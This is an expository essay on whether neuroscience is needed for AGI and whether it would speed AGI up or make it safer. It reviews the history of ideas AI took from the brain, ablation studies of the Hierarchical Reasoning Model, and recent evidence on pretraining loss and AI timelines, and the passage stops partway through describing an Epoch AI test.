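# The value of neuroscience for AI safety and AI capabilities

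## What does it mean for AI to learn from the brain?

Some neuroscientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers work together under the label NeuroAI, which covers using neuroscience to improve AI and using AI to study the brain. Much of the dispute over the value of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, including learning new fields. The human brain is the only system that everybody agrees has this range. Understanding it better might therefore affect when people build AGI, what AGI can do (its capabilities), and whether it does what people want and avoids serious harm (its safety).

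People who discuss the subject often run three claims together:

- Brain science is necessary for AGI. Nobody will build AGI without learning more about how the brain works.
- Brain science would bring AGI sooner.
- Brain science would make AGI safer.

A person can accept any one of these three claims and reject the other two. Suppose a government is deciding whether to fund a ten-year project on how the human brain learns and what drives it. A chip designer might say that the knowledge is necessary, because AGI has to copy the brain's way of learning, but that it has no bearing on safety. The designer might also think the project wouldn't bring AGI any sooner, because the computers to run such a system are thirty years off and neuroscientists will have the answer long before then anyway. A software engineer might expect companies to reach AGI without the project by enlarging their existing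 systems, but think that a good account of how children learn from a few examples would save those companies several years, with no gain in safety. A psychiatrist might think that the project won't change when AGI arrives, but that knowing why people care about one another would give engineers something to copy to make AGI safer.

Mixed positions like these appear in the actual debate. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that partial understanding of the brain would be dangerous because it would speed up AI. By contrast, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) mentions the hope that an AI whose architecture resembles the brain's might be easier to align with human values.

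### Marr's three levels

"Learning from the brain" also leaves open what to copy. The usual way to distinguish the options comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that understanding a machine that processes information requires understanding it at three levels. He used a supermarket cash register as the example.

The most abstract level describes what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derives the reason from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not change the total, nor should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Buying an item and returning it should leave the shopper with the money they started with. Together these conditions define addition, so a register that multiplied the prices would compute the wrong thing even if it multiplied correctly.

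The algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, comes next, along with the way the machine represents the numbers. A cash register might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry whenever a sum exceeds 9. The procedure depends on the notation, and adding is easy in Arabic or binary numerals but awkward in Roman ones.

The lowest level is the physical implementation, which in the register is wires and transistors. A child adding on paper from right to left may follow the same algorithm with quite different equipment. Marr also describes a computer that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It plays tic-tac-toe using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

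The levels constrain one another, but loosely enough to leave a wide choice at each. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas the conventional computers of Marr's day had roughly as many connections as logic gates, so parallel algorithms suit a brain better. Marr thought the top level mattered most. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, because the shape of a feather makes no sense without aerodynamics. He also urged great caution in inferring an algorithm from the behaviour of individual neurons.

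### Brain-like AGI, neuromorphic hardware and whole brain emulation

Marr's levels separate three projects that all go by the name "brain-inspired".

*Brain-like AGI* is AGI that uses the brain's main learning and decision algorithms, without copying its cells. It could run on ordinary computer chips, just as a child and a cash register can add by the same method. The definition doesn't specify how the algorithms are discovered. An engineer might find them by experiment without ever reading a neuroscience paper, so a person can expect AGI to be brain-like and still deny that neuroscience is necessary to build it.

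*Neuromorphic hardware* resembles the brain at the level of physical implementation. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) defines neuromorphic computing as the design of hardware that mimics the structure of biological neural networks and their signalling by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. The main aim is to save energy. Riaz (2026) explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that the brain runs on about 20 watts, partly because it uses energy only where something is happening and partly because its synapses, the junctions between neurons, both store and process information. An ordinary computer uses a good deal of energy moving data between its separate memory and processor. Neuromorphic chips bring the two closer together and compute only when a signal arrives.

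Such a chip does not need a brain-like algorithm. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a small, 370-million-parameter language model to a neuromorphic chip from Intel. They chose a model that replaces matrix multiplications with additions and other simpler operations. They estimated that it would generate text almost three times as fast as similar-sized language models on a small Nvidia board, using about half the energy per token (a word or piece of a word). These figures are preliminary, and the same model runs on a standard graphics processor. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) describes a processor that can simulate more than 150,000 spiking neurons and can also run deep networks, the many-layered artificial neural networks behind most current AI. A faster or more energy-efficient chip might still matter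 for AGI, but it would not explain how the brain learns.

*Whole brain emulation* is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The standard account, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), describes scanning a brain's structure in detail and building a software model from the scan. In their terms, a simulation reproduces only the outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model that has learned from somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

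Unlike brain-like AGI, emulation might not require anyone to understand how the brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that it would be enough to have a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Similarly, someone could copy a cash register wire by wire and get a working register without learning what it means to carry a digit, because copying the wiring also copies the algorithm.

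A central ingredient is the connectome, a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and their connections. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of 2025 complete synapse-level connectomes existed only for small animals, such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. For mice and humans, the largest reconstructed pieces were about a cubic millimetre. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. Some useful brain mechanisms may be copyable sooner. Software that reproduces these mechanisms without reproducing a person is called *partial brain emulation*.

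### A short tour of the brain

Four parts of the brain come up again and again in these debates.

- The **cortex**, the folded outer sheet, learns models of the world and supports perception, language and planning.
- The **basal ganglia**, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum, help select actions and learn from reward.
- The **hypothalamus**, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates the body's needs and contains circuits for drives such as hunger and parental care.
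- The **brainstem**, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, keeps breathing and heartbeat going and controls many inborn reactions.

### Reward and value

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Engineers use the term for a family of computer algorithms, and neuroscientists use it for a way that animals learn.

The *reward function* is the rule that determines how much reward a situation or action yields. For a puppy that gets biscuits from a tin, the rule might be 1 for eating a biscuit and 0 for everything else. The puppy does not have to learn that food is good when it is hungry. The *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. The sound of the tin opening yields no reward in itself, but if a biscuit follows eight times out of ten, an experienced puppy's estimate for that sound should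 be about 0.8. A new puppy's estimate starts at zero and rises as the puppy corrects it by the reward prediction error. This error is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward previously expected.

In the usual notation, the value of a situation *s* is the average of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

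Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, E is the average over possible outcomes given how the learner behaves, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly rewards lose weight with delay. A value function is a learner's approximation to V.

The distinction matters because the reward function and the value function have different origins. In a computer system, programmers supply the reward function, either directly or by training another model to give the scores, while the system learns the value function from experience. Two puppies that like biscuits equally will learn to value the biscuit tin differently if the tin in one puppy's home is always empty.

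### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has used this vocabulary to divide the whole brain into two parts. Byrnes's series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* uses this division throughout. *Two subsystems*, a part of the series last revised in January 2026, explains it in full.

The *learning subsystem*, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume. According to Byrnes, it learns "from scratch", meaning that genes specify its learning algorithms and general layout, but its outputs are random early in life and become useful only through experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely inborn. It runs specific reactions, such as shivering or vomiting, and sends the learning subsystem the reward signals that shape what it learns. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example,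 a human brainstem might reward high social status and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts, so broadly similar learning algorithms produce very different behavior.

Mice run when they see a dark blob expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Byrnes argues that genes cannot wire this reaction to the visual cortex, because each mouse's learning determines which cortical neurons, if any, represent such a blob. The reaction needs an inborn detector, which the superior colliculus, a separate visual centre in the brainstem, can supply.

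Byrnes's picture of two brain subsystems resembles the old idea of a "lizard brain" with a modern brain on top. Biologists have discarded that idea, and Byrnes rejects it too. He holds that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems.

The division is a hypothesis that some neuroscientists would dispute, mainly over whether the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter of that claim, and expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker and from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. Researchers in these traditions think that evolution gives the cortex innate specialised abilities. A critic can accept that the hypothalamus and brainstem supply many drives and still deny that the rest of the brain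 learns from scratch.

Byrnes argues that if all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from an inborn reward function, then the builders of a brain-like AGI will also have to write a reward function, and they can write whatever they like.

### How today's language models learn

Large language models learn differently, in two main stages. In the first, training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. This gives the model most of its knowledge of language and the world. In the second, developers use reinforcement learning, usually after training the model on examples of good answers. The model produces answers, and each gets a score from human raters, from another model trained to predict the raters' judgements, or from an automatic check, such as running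 a program to see whether it works. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In Byrnes's account, the cortex also makes predictions, so prediction alone doesn't distinguish brains from language models. After the first stage of training, a language model acts by producing the text it predicts, and in that sense it imitates people. An animal that predicts what it will see next still has to choose what to do, and on his account reward shapes that choice from the start. Byrnes thinks the abilities of language models come overwhelmingly from imitation. This is a judgement about how much each stage of training contributes, and developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning since 2024.

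### Differential development

*Differential development* means speeding up work that reduces risk relative to work that increases it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002 under the name "differential technological development". Suppose the government's ten-year project would bring AGI two years sooner but save safety researchers five years of work that they need to finish before AGI arrives. The project might well be worth supporting, because it would speed up safety work more than it would speed up AGI. If it instead brought AGI five years sooner and saved safety researchers two years, the same comparison would count against it, even though it would still produce useful safety research.

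People who believe brain science both speeds up AGI and makes it safer have to say how large each effect is, possibly separately for different kinds of brain research. The net effect could be good for work on how the cortex learns and bad for work on how the hypothalamus generates drives, or the reverse.

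## How much has AI owed to neuroscience so far?

People who expect brain research to bring AGI sooner often point to its past contributions to AI. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola et al., 2022) calls neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. Its 27 signatories include the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, so the view has support outside neuroscience. The Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman reviewed much of the same history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (*Biological Cybernetics*, 2024) and disagreed. He argues that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

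How much AI owes to neuroscience depends both on which ideas came from neuroscience first and on whether AI researchers would have found them anyway. If engineers would have reached an idea a few years later, brain research saved them little time. No one can know for certain whether they would have, but there is some evidence when engineers reached an idea independently, or when a system worked just as well without the part that came from biology.

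### The artificial neuron

In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described the neuron as a device that is either on or off. In the simplest version it adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs and a threshold of two, it fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". With a threshold of one, it computes "or". A network of such units can carry out logical calculations.

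Early AI clearly drew on neuroscience. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of a digital computer cited only one work, the paper by McCulloch and Pitts, and spent a chapter on whether the machine was sufficiently like a brain, according to The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron added learning in 1958. Each connection had a weight, a number that set how much that input counted, and the machine adjusted its weights according to whether its predictions were right. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that brains learn in a similar way, by strengthening the connections they use.

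The 1943 model described real neurons poorly. The science historian Matthew Cobb calls it "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). His example is a maggot neuron that detects when the body has stretched too far. It has 130 inputs and fires faster the more the body stretches, so its signal varies by degree. Neuroscience also did not directly provide backpropagation, the method that made networks with many layers trainable. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weights accordingly.

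The NeuroAI side's strongest example is the idea of connecting many simple units and storing what the machine has learned in the strengths of the connections. The people who first proposed this were thinking about brains, and nearly all current AI, including language models, still works this way. The idea was less obvious than logic gates or weighted sums. Computers would probably have had logic gates without McCulloch and Pitts, because Claude Shannon had shown in a 1937 thesis that electrical switches can do logic, and statisticians had been fitting weighted sums to data since the early nineteenth century.

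### Convolutional networks

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They found cells that responded to light in one small part of the field of view, and successive layers of cells that responded to increasingly complex patterns. Kunihiko Fukushima based an artificial neural network on this arrangement in 1980. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten digits, and its successors came to dominate computer vision.

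Such a network is called convolutional because it slides the same small detector across the whole image. Suppose the image is 100 by 100 pixels and the detector looks at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The detector needs 25 weights, one for each pixel in the patch. The patch fits in 9,216 positions, so a network with a separate detector for each position would have to learn 230,400 weights instead of 25.

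Gershman points out that this reuse contradicts the biology. It treats the cells in a layer as shifted copies of one another, but Hubel and Wiesel reported in their first paper that the cells varied in shape and symmetry and responded to regions ranging from 4 to 10 degrees across. In 1974 they found that these regions grow larger away from the centre of gaze. Fukushima's network and its successors left out this variation, which made them more practical.

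The layered plan came from neuroscience. But an engineer who wants to recognise a digit anywhere on a page has a good reason to reuse one detector, even without knowing any neuroscience, so AI researchers would probably have found convolution eventually, though no one knows how much later. Zador and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks took decades to follow Hubel and Wiesel because neuroscience and AI had drifted apart. A lack of computing power explains at least part of the delay. Quanta Magazine dates networks with dozens of layers to the 2010s, when researchers learned to run many calculations at once on smaller chips.

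Neuroscientists later used convolutional networks as models of the visual cortex, though the fit is far from complete. Gershman notes that recent models of the early visual areas predict neural activity only slightly better than an untrained network does.

### Learning from reward and replaying experience

Temporal-difference learning is a way of learning a value function by correcting each estimate using the next one. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who did much of the early work, drew on psychologists' studies of how animals learn to expect rewards. Gershman thinks this influence was weak. Sutton and Barto modelled largely the same animal data in 1981 and 1990, but they had the algorithm only the second time, after years spent clarifying the engineering problem. In the 1990s, neuroscientists borrowed the algorithm to explain the activity of dopamine neurons.

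It is also doubtful that AI owes experience replay to neuroscience. DeepMind used this technique in the program it published in 2015 for playing 49 Atari video games. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order tends to learn badly. DeepMind's program stored its recent experience and trained on random samples from the store. In DeepMind's own tests, the average score on the game *Breakout* was about 317 with replay and about 10 without it.

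Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and colleagues wrote in 2017 that theories about the brain's memory systems had directly inspired experience replay. In these theories, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and replays them during sleep so that the cortex can learn from them slowly. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay by 1992, arguing that it is wasteful to learn from an experience once and throw it away. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published the best-known early evidence of replay in sleeping rats in 1994, although others had seen hints of it before. AI researchers therefore did not need that evidence to come up with replay, though neuroscience may still have encouraged DeepMind to try it.

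### The transformer

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017 and is the most awkward case for the view that studying the brain advances AI. Anthony Zador, the first author of the NeuroAI position paper, calls transformers "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI" in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024). He sees very little in them that he would expect to find in a brain, and attributes their success to how well they suit current graphics processors.

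Transformers seem to owe more to neuroscience than they do because they use an operation called attention. For each pair of words in a passage, the network computes how relevant one is to the other and uses the result to set how much information passes between them. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that most cognitive neuroscientists use the word "attention" differently, to mean selective processing guided by expectations or by what a person is trying to do. The operation also multiplies two sets of activity together, which neurons could do only awkwardly, whereas most neural networks multiply activity by connection weights. Before 2017, the brain-inspired choice for language was a recurrent network, which retains a trace of earlier words by feeding its activity back into itself. Transformers dropped this feedback and instead label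 each word with its position.

NeuroAI's supporters have described the link between brain research and attention in artificial networks in different ways. The 2022 position paper says only that brain research "loosely inspired" attention, while *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) lists attention among several advances that each came from a specific neuroscience finding. Zador's remark to Middlebrooks fits the evidence better. A transformer still stores what it has learned in connection weights, an idea from the 1940s and 1950s, but neuroscience contributed little to its distinctive features.

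### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) makes the best-known argument against copying the mind in *The Bitter Lesson*, though he does not mention neuroscience. He claims that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the vocal tract.

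Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off. Search and learning keep improving as computers get cheaper, and eventually outperform built-in knowledge. Sutton adds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover them.

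Sutton's argument counts against some uses of neuroscience much more than others. Measuring how the visual cortex represents faces and wiring those representations into a program would be the mistake he warns against, but discovering the rule by which the cortex learns representations would provide a general learning method, which is what he recommends. Sutton's own field, reinforcement learning, has roots partly in psychology. He also says that modern computer vision networks have discarded the earlier hand-designed features but kept convolution.

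In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the winning methods also needed a great deal of human ingenuity. He thinks Sutton counts only the ingenuity these methods save and ignores the ingenuity they require elsewhere. Convolution is a fair example, since somebody had to invent it. The bitter lesson is a good reason to doubt that detailed knowledge of what brains represent will help AI much, but it leaves open where the next general method will come from.

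### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Claims of brain inspiration are easy to make and seldom tested. An exception is the claim by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, that they based the design of their model (HRM) on the brain. They cited three features of the cortex: higher areas combine information over longer periods than lower ones, different areas work at different speeds, and feedback connections let the brain refine a first impression.

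HRM has a fast module and a slow module. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow one stays fixed. The slow module then updates once, using the fast module's result, and gives the fast module a new starting point. After a few such cycles, the model produces an answer. An outer loop can then repeat the whole process up to 16 times, each time continuing from where the model left off.

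The main test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows two or three pairs of grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 40.3%, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model. HRM had 27 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and had trained on about 1,000 examples.

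ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, then tested HRM on puzzles that are not public. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the model scores 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The testers considered 32% impressive for such a small model. They also ran a series of ablations, which are tests that remove or replace one part of a system and leave the rest alone to measure the difference. If the score barely changes, the system didn't need that part for that task. The part might still matter on another task, or in a system where nothing else could make up for its absence.

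First, the team replaced the two-speed network with an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. Without any special tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, and the two were level with a single pass through the outer loop. Even the 5-point gap may overstate the value of the hierarchy, because HRM used more computation than the transformer.

The outer loop made a much bigger difference. Allowing one round of refinement during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from training with the loop. A model trained with it scored over 15 points higher than one trained without it, even when both were limited to a single pass.

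The choice of training puzzles also mattered. HRM had trained on the worked examples, but not the answers, from the 400 puzzles it would be tested on, along with 560 other puzzles. When the team left out the other 560, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM had therefore mostly learned the rules of the particular puzzles in the test. It cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifying label it did not see in training. It also needed rotated and recoloured copies of each puzzle, although 300 copies worked nearly as well as the 1,000 Wang and colleagues used.

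Some ideas inspired by the brain may still have helped HRM. Wang and colleagues also presented feedback as a principle taken from the brain, and they linked their method of training at every pass to brain rhythms that control when learning happens. But AI researchers already had the most useful part of HRM, its outer loop. As ARC Prize notes, the loop resembles an earlier AI design, the Universal Transformer, which had both a refinement loop and a learned rule for when to stop.

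Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) dropped the hierarchy and the biological reasoning and used one tiny network that repeatedly revises its own answer. With 7 million parameters, the network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and *Less is More* won first place in the 2025 ARC Prize's paper awards, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Wang and colleagues had corrected only the last steps of each pass during training, partly because this seemed more biologically plausible than tracing errors back through every step. In an ablation, Jolicoeur-Martineau's model solved 56.5% of a set of very hard Sudokus with that shortcut, and 87.4% when training traced errors back through a full round of revision.

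Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, compared separate fast and slow modules with a single shared module, using equal numbers of parameters. The separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and the shared one did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, so they concluded that such models don't need an explicit hierarchy. Repetition clearly mattered on some tasks. A network without it solved 18% of the Sudokus, compared with 50% for HRM. It is less clear that every kind of hierarchy is unnecessary. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, added another level of nesting to three such models and found no consistent benefit, but they had so little computing power that none of the models solved more than a few puzzles.

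Wang and colleagues also cited a resemblance between HRM and the brain as evidence. After training, activity in the slow module varied along about three times as many independent dimensions as activity in the fast one. In the mouse cortex, the corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas is about 2.25. An untrained copy of HRM showed no such difference, so the pattern came from learning. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. The ablations suggest that a network can develop a brain-like pattern even when the brain-like part of its design adds little to its score.

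### Broad ideas and detailed circuits

Most of the ideas AI has taken from neuroscience so far can each be stated in a sentence, such as "learning changes the strengths of connections" or "vision works in layers". Engineers have rarely copied a particular circuit. Even when they had detailed measurements, as Fukushima did, they kept the general structure and ignored much of the detail.

One possible explanation is that the brain's most useful lessons were simple, and that AI had absorbed most of them by 1990. Zador and colleagues instead see a missed opportunity. They concede that AI's recent borrowings often rest on decades-old findings, but say that neuroscientists have learned an enormous amount since and that few engineers know about it.

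The 2026 *NeuroAI and Beyond* report makes the fullest case that this newer knowledge will matter. It came out of a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025. The report lists three gaps in current AI that its authors think larger models alone are unlikely to close:

- AI deals poorly with the physical world. It can pass a bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. The report recommends designing a robot's body and its controller together, as evolution did, and training systems to predict the results of their own actions.
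- AI learns in a limited way. Most systems stop learning once training ends, and one that reads medical scans well at one hospital may do worse at another with different scanners. Brains learn over many timescales, and chemical signals adjust how and when they do so.
- AI needs a great deal of energy and data. To save energy, the report proposes computing only when a signal arrives, as neuromorphic chips do.

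On the second gap, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report from the same workshop, contrasts the many speeds of biological learning with just two in a language model: slow training, and fast answering that leaves the weights unchanged.

These real differences between brains and current AI show that better solutions exist, but not that engineers must study brains to find them. Predictions about what AI cannot do without help from biology also have a mixed record. Zador told Middlebrooks that until the week he first used ChatGPT, he had insisted that a language model with no experience of the physical world would never be any good. He then took comfort when an early version wrongly answered a question about why uncooked spaghetti makes bad shoelaces, but GPT-4 answered the same question at length.

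More data about the brain may not help by itself. Gershman argues that researchers can't find principles in recordings unless they know what kind of structure to look for. Neuroscientists took many of their best theories from other fields, including information theory from engineering and models of memory from statistical physics. The position paper comes close to agreeing when it says the greatest challenge is to decide which details of the brain matter for AI. Gershman suggests a more modest use for neuroscience, as a check. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, the engineers have some reason to think they are on the right track.

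Neuroscientists have never been able to give engineers a complete account of how the cortex learns, so the history doesn't show how engineers would use one. They might use nearly all of it, or only part of it, as Fukushima did with Hubel and Wiesel's findings about cells in the visual cortex.

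## Can AGI be reached without learning more about the brain?

A single AGI built without further neuroscience would disprove the claim that AGI requires learning more about the brain, but nobody has built one yet. For now, people disagree about how far current methods will go and whether fixing AI's remaining weaknesses requires knowledge that can only come from studying brains.

### Aircraft and birds

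The usual argument that AI can do without neuroscience is an analogy with flight. Birds showed that something heavier than air can fly, but airliners have no feathers and don't flap their wings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard AI textbook that people succeeded in flying when they stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics.

The Wright brothers did take one idea about control from birds. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards and concluded that they keep their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers' early machines kept theirs by twisting their wings too. For lift, the brothers relied on measurements of model wings in a home-made wind tunnel. Like the idea of twisting the wings, most of what AI has borrowed from the brain can be stated in a sentence.

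The analogy with aircraft and birds is weaker as a prediction about AGI. An airliner can't land on a branch, find its own fuel or mend a broken wing, but it doesn't need to, because airlines only want to carry people quickly. AGI has to cover roughly the full range of human cognitive work, so its builders can't choose only the tasks that suit their machine. Aeronautical engineers also had a theory that applied to both birds and aircraft, and AI has no agreed equivalent.

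In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict (or equivalently, to compress) a very large body of data. If so, engineers can track their progress by how well their systems predict, without referring to brains.

### How fast current methods are improving

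The standard measure of prediction is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. For each token in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

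Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a new model gives to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's loss has been falling too.

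gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation for the sudden bend in OpenAI's curve in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, in a model it finished around March 2026. If so, OpenAI has been catching up, and the curve may flatten again.

The measure has problems as well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, and notes that the sample of code was small. The chart also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss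 does not measure those. A steep fall in the loss is therefore good evidence that current methods can still improve models, but a poor guide to when they will produce AGI.

Better prediction can also come from better data rather than a better learner. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations. Six years of improvements to the data cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, while improvements to the models cut it by a factor of 3.7. These were small training runs with public recipes, and the leading companies' private methods may have saved more computation. But if the same holds for the largest models, better training data has contributed more to AI progress than improvements in how models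 learn from it.

The boldest forecasts rest on a different kind of evidence, AI's own contribution to AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise the evaluators. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these estimates properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

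In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took those estimates to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The group, from the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Its members see a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will beat top experts at virtually everything, which would more than qualify it as AGI.

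Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at less than 4%. That explains why they moved their dates so far. It is also a reason to be careful with the new dates, which come partly from the same model, adjusted to fit an observation it had failed to predict.

### What might be missing

Byrnes thinks that brains use a learning algorithm that engineers have not yet found, and that language models will not become AGI without something like it. One objection is that there may be many ways to be intelligent, as there are many ways to fly. Byrnes answers that some problems have one best algorithm, and that anyone who works on them long enough will find it.

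His example is the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. For *N* measurements, the direct method takes about *N*² multiplications, while the fast one takes about *N* log₂ *N*. For a million measurements, that is 20 million instead of a trillion, so anyone who handles large signals would soon switch to the fast method. Carl Friedrich Gauss discovered it in 1805, and James Cooley and John Tukey rediscovered it in 1965. If learning about the world and acting in it is a problem of this kind, evolution and engineers should arrive at much the same algorithm.

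The example is a better argument for expecting AGI to be brain-like than for funding neuroscience. Cooley and Tukey found Gauss's method by working on the problem, without studying Gauss. It is also unclear whether intelligence has a single best method. There are several good ways to sort a list, for instance, and the best one depends on the list and the computer. Brains and graphics processors may likewise suit different methods, because a brain has to work with slow, noisy cells that mostly communicate with their neighbours.

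Critics of current AI most often say that it lacks *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning after training ends. A new employee may be of little use in the first week but indispensable a year later, having learned a great deal that nobody wrote down. A language model normally starts each session with the same weights as the last one, plus whatever text it receives. It can learn quickly within a session. It can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example, and it can work with a new programming tool after reading the manual once. People disagree about whether this kind of learning, helped by notes from earlier sessions, can replace months of changes to the weights. Byrnes doubts that it can, at least in fields where people have to form new concepts and then build further concepts on them.

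If AGI requires a method that is still missing, AI might invent it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. The testers chose a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper on this technique to devise their own training method that would do as well. Each model got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

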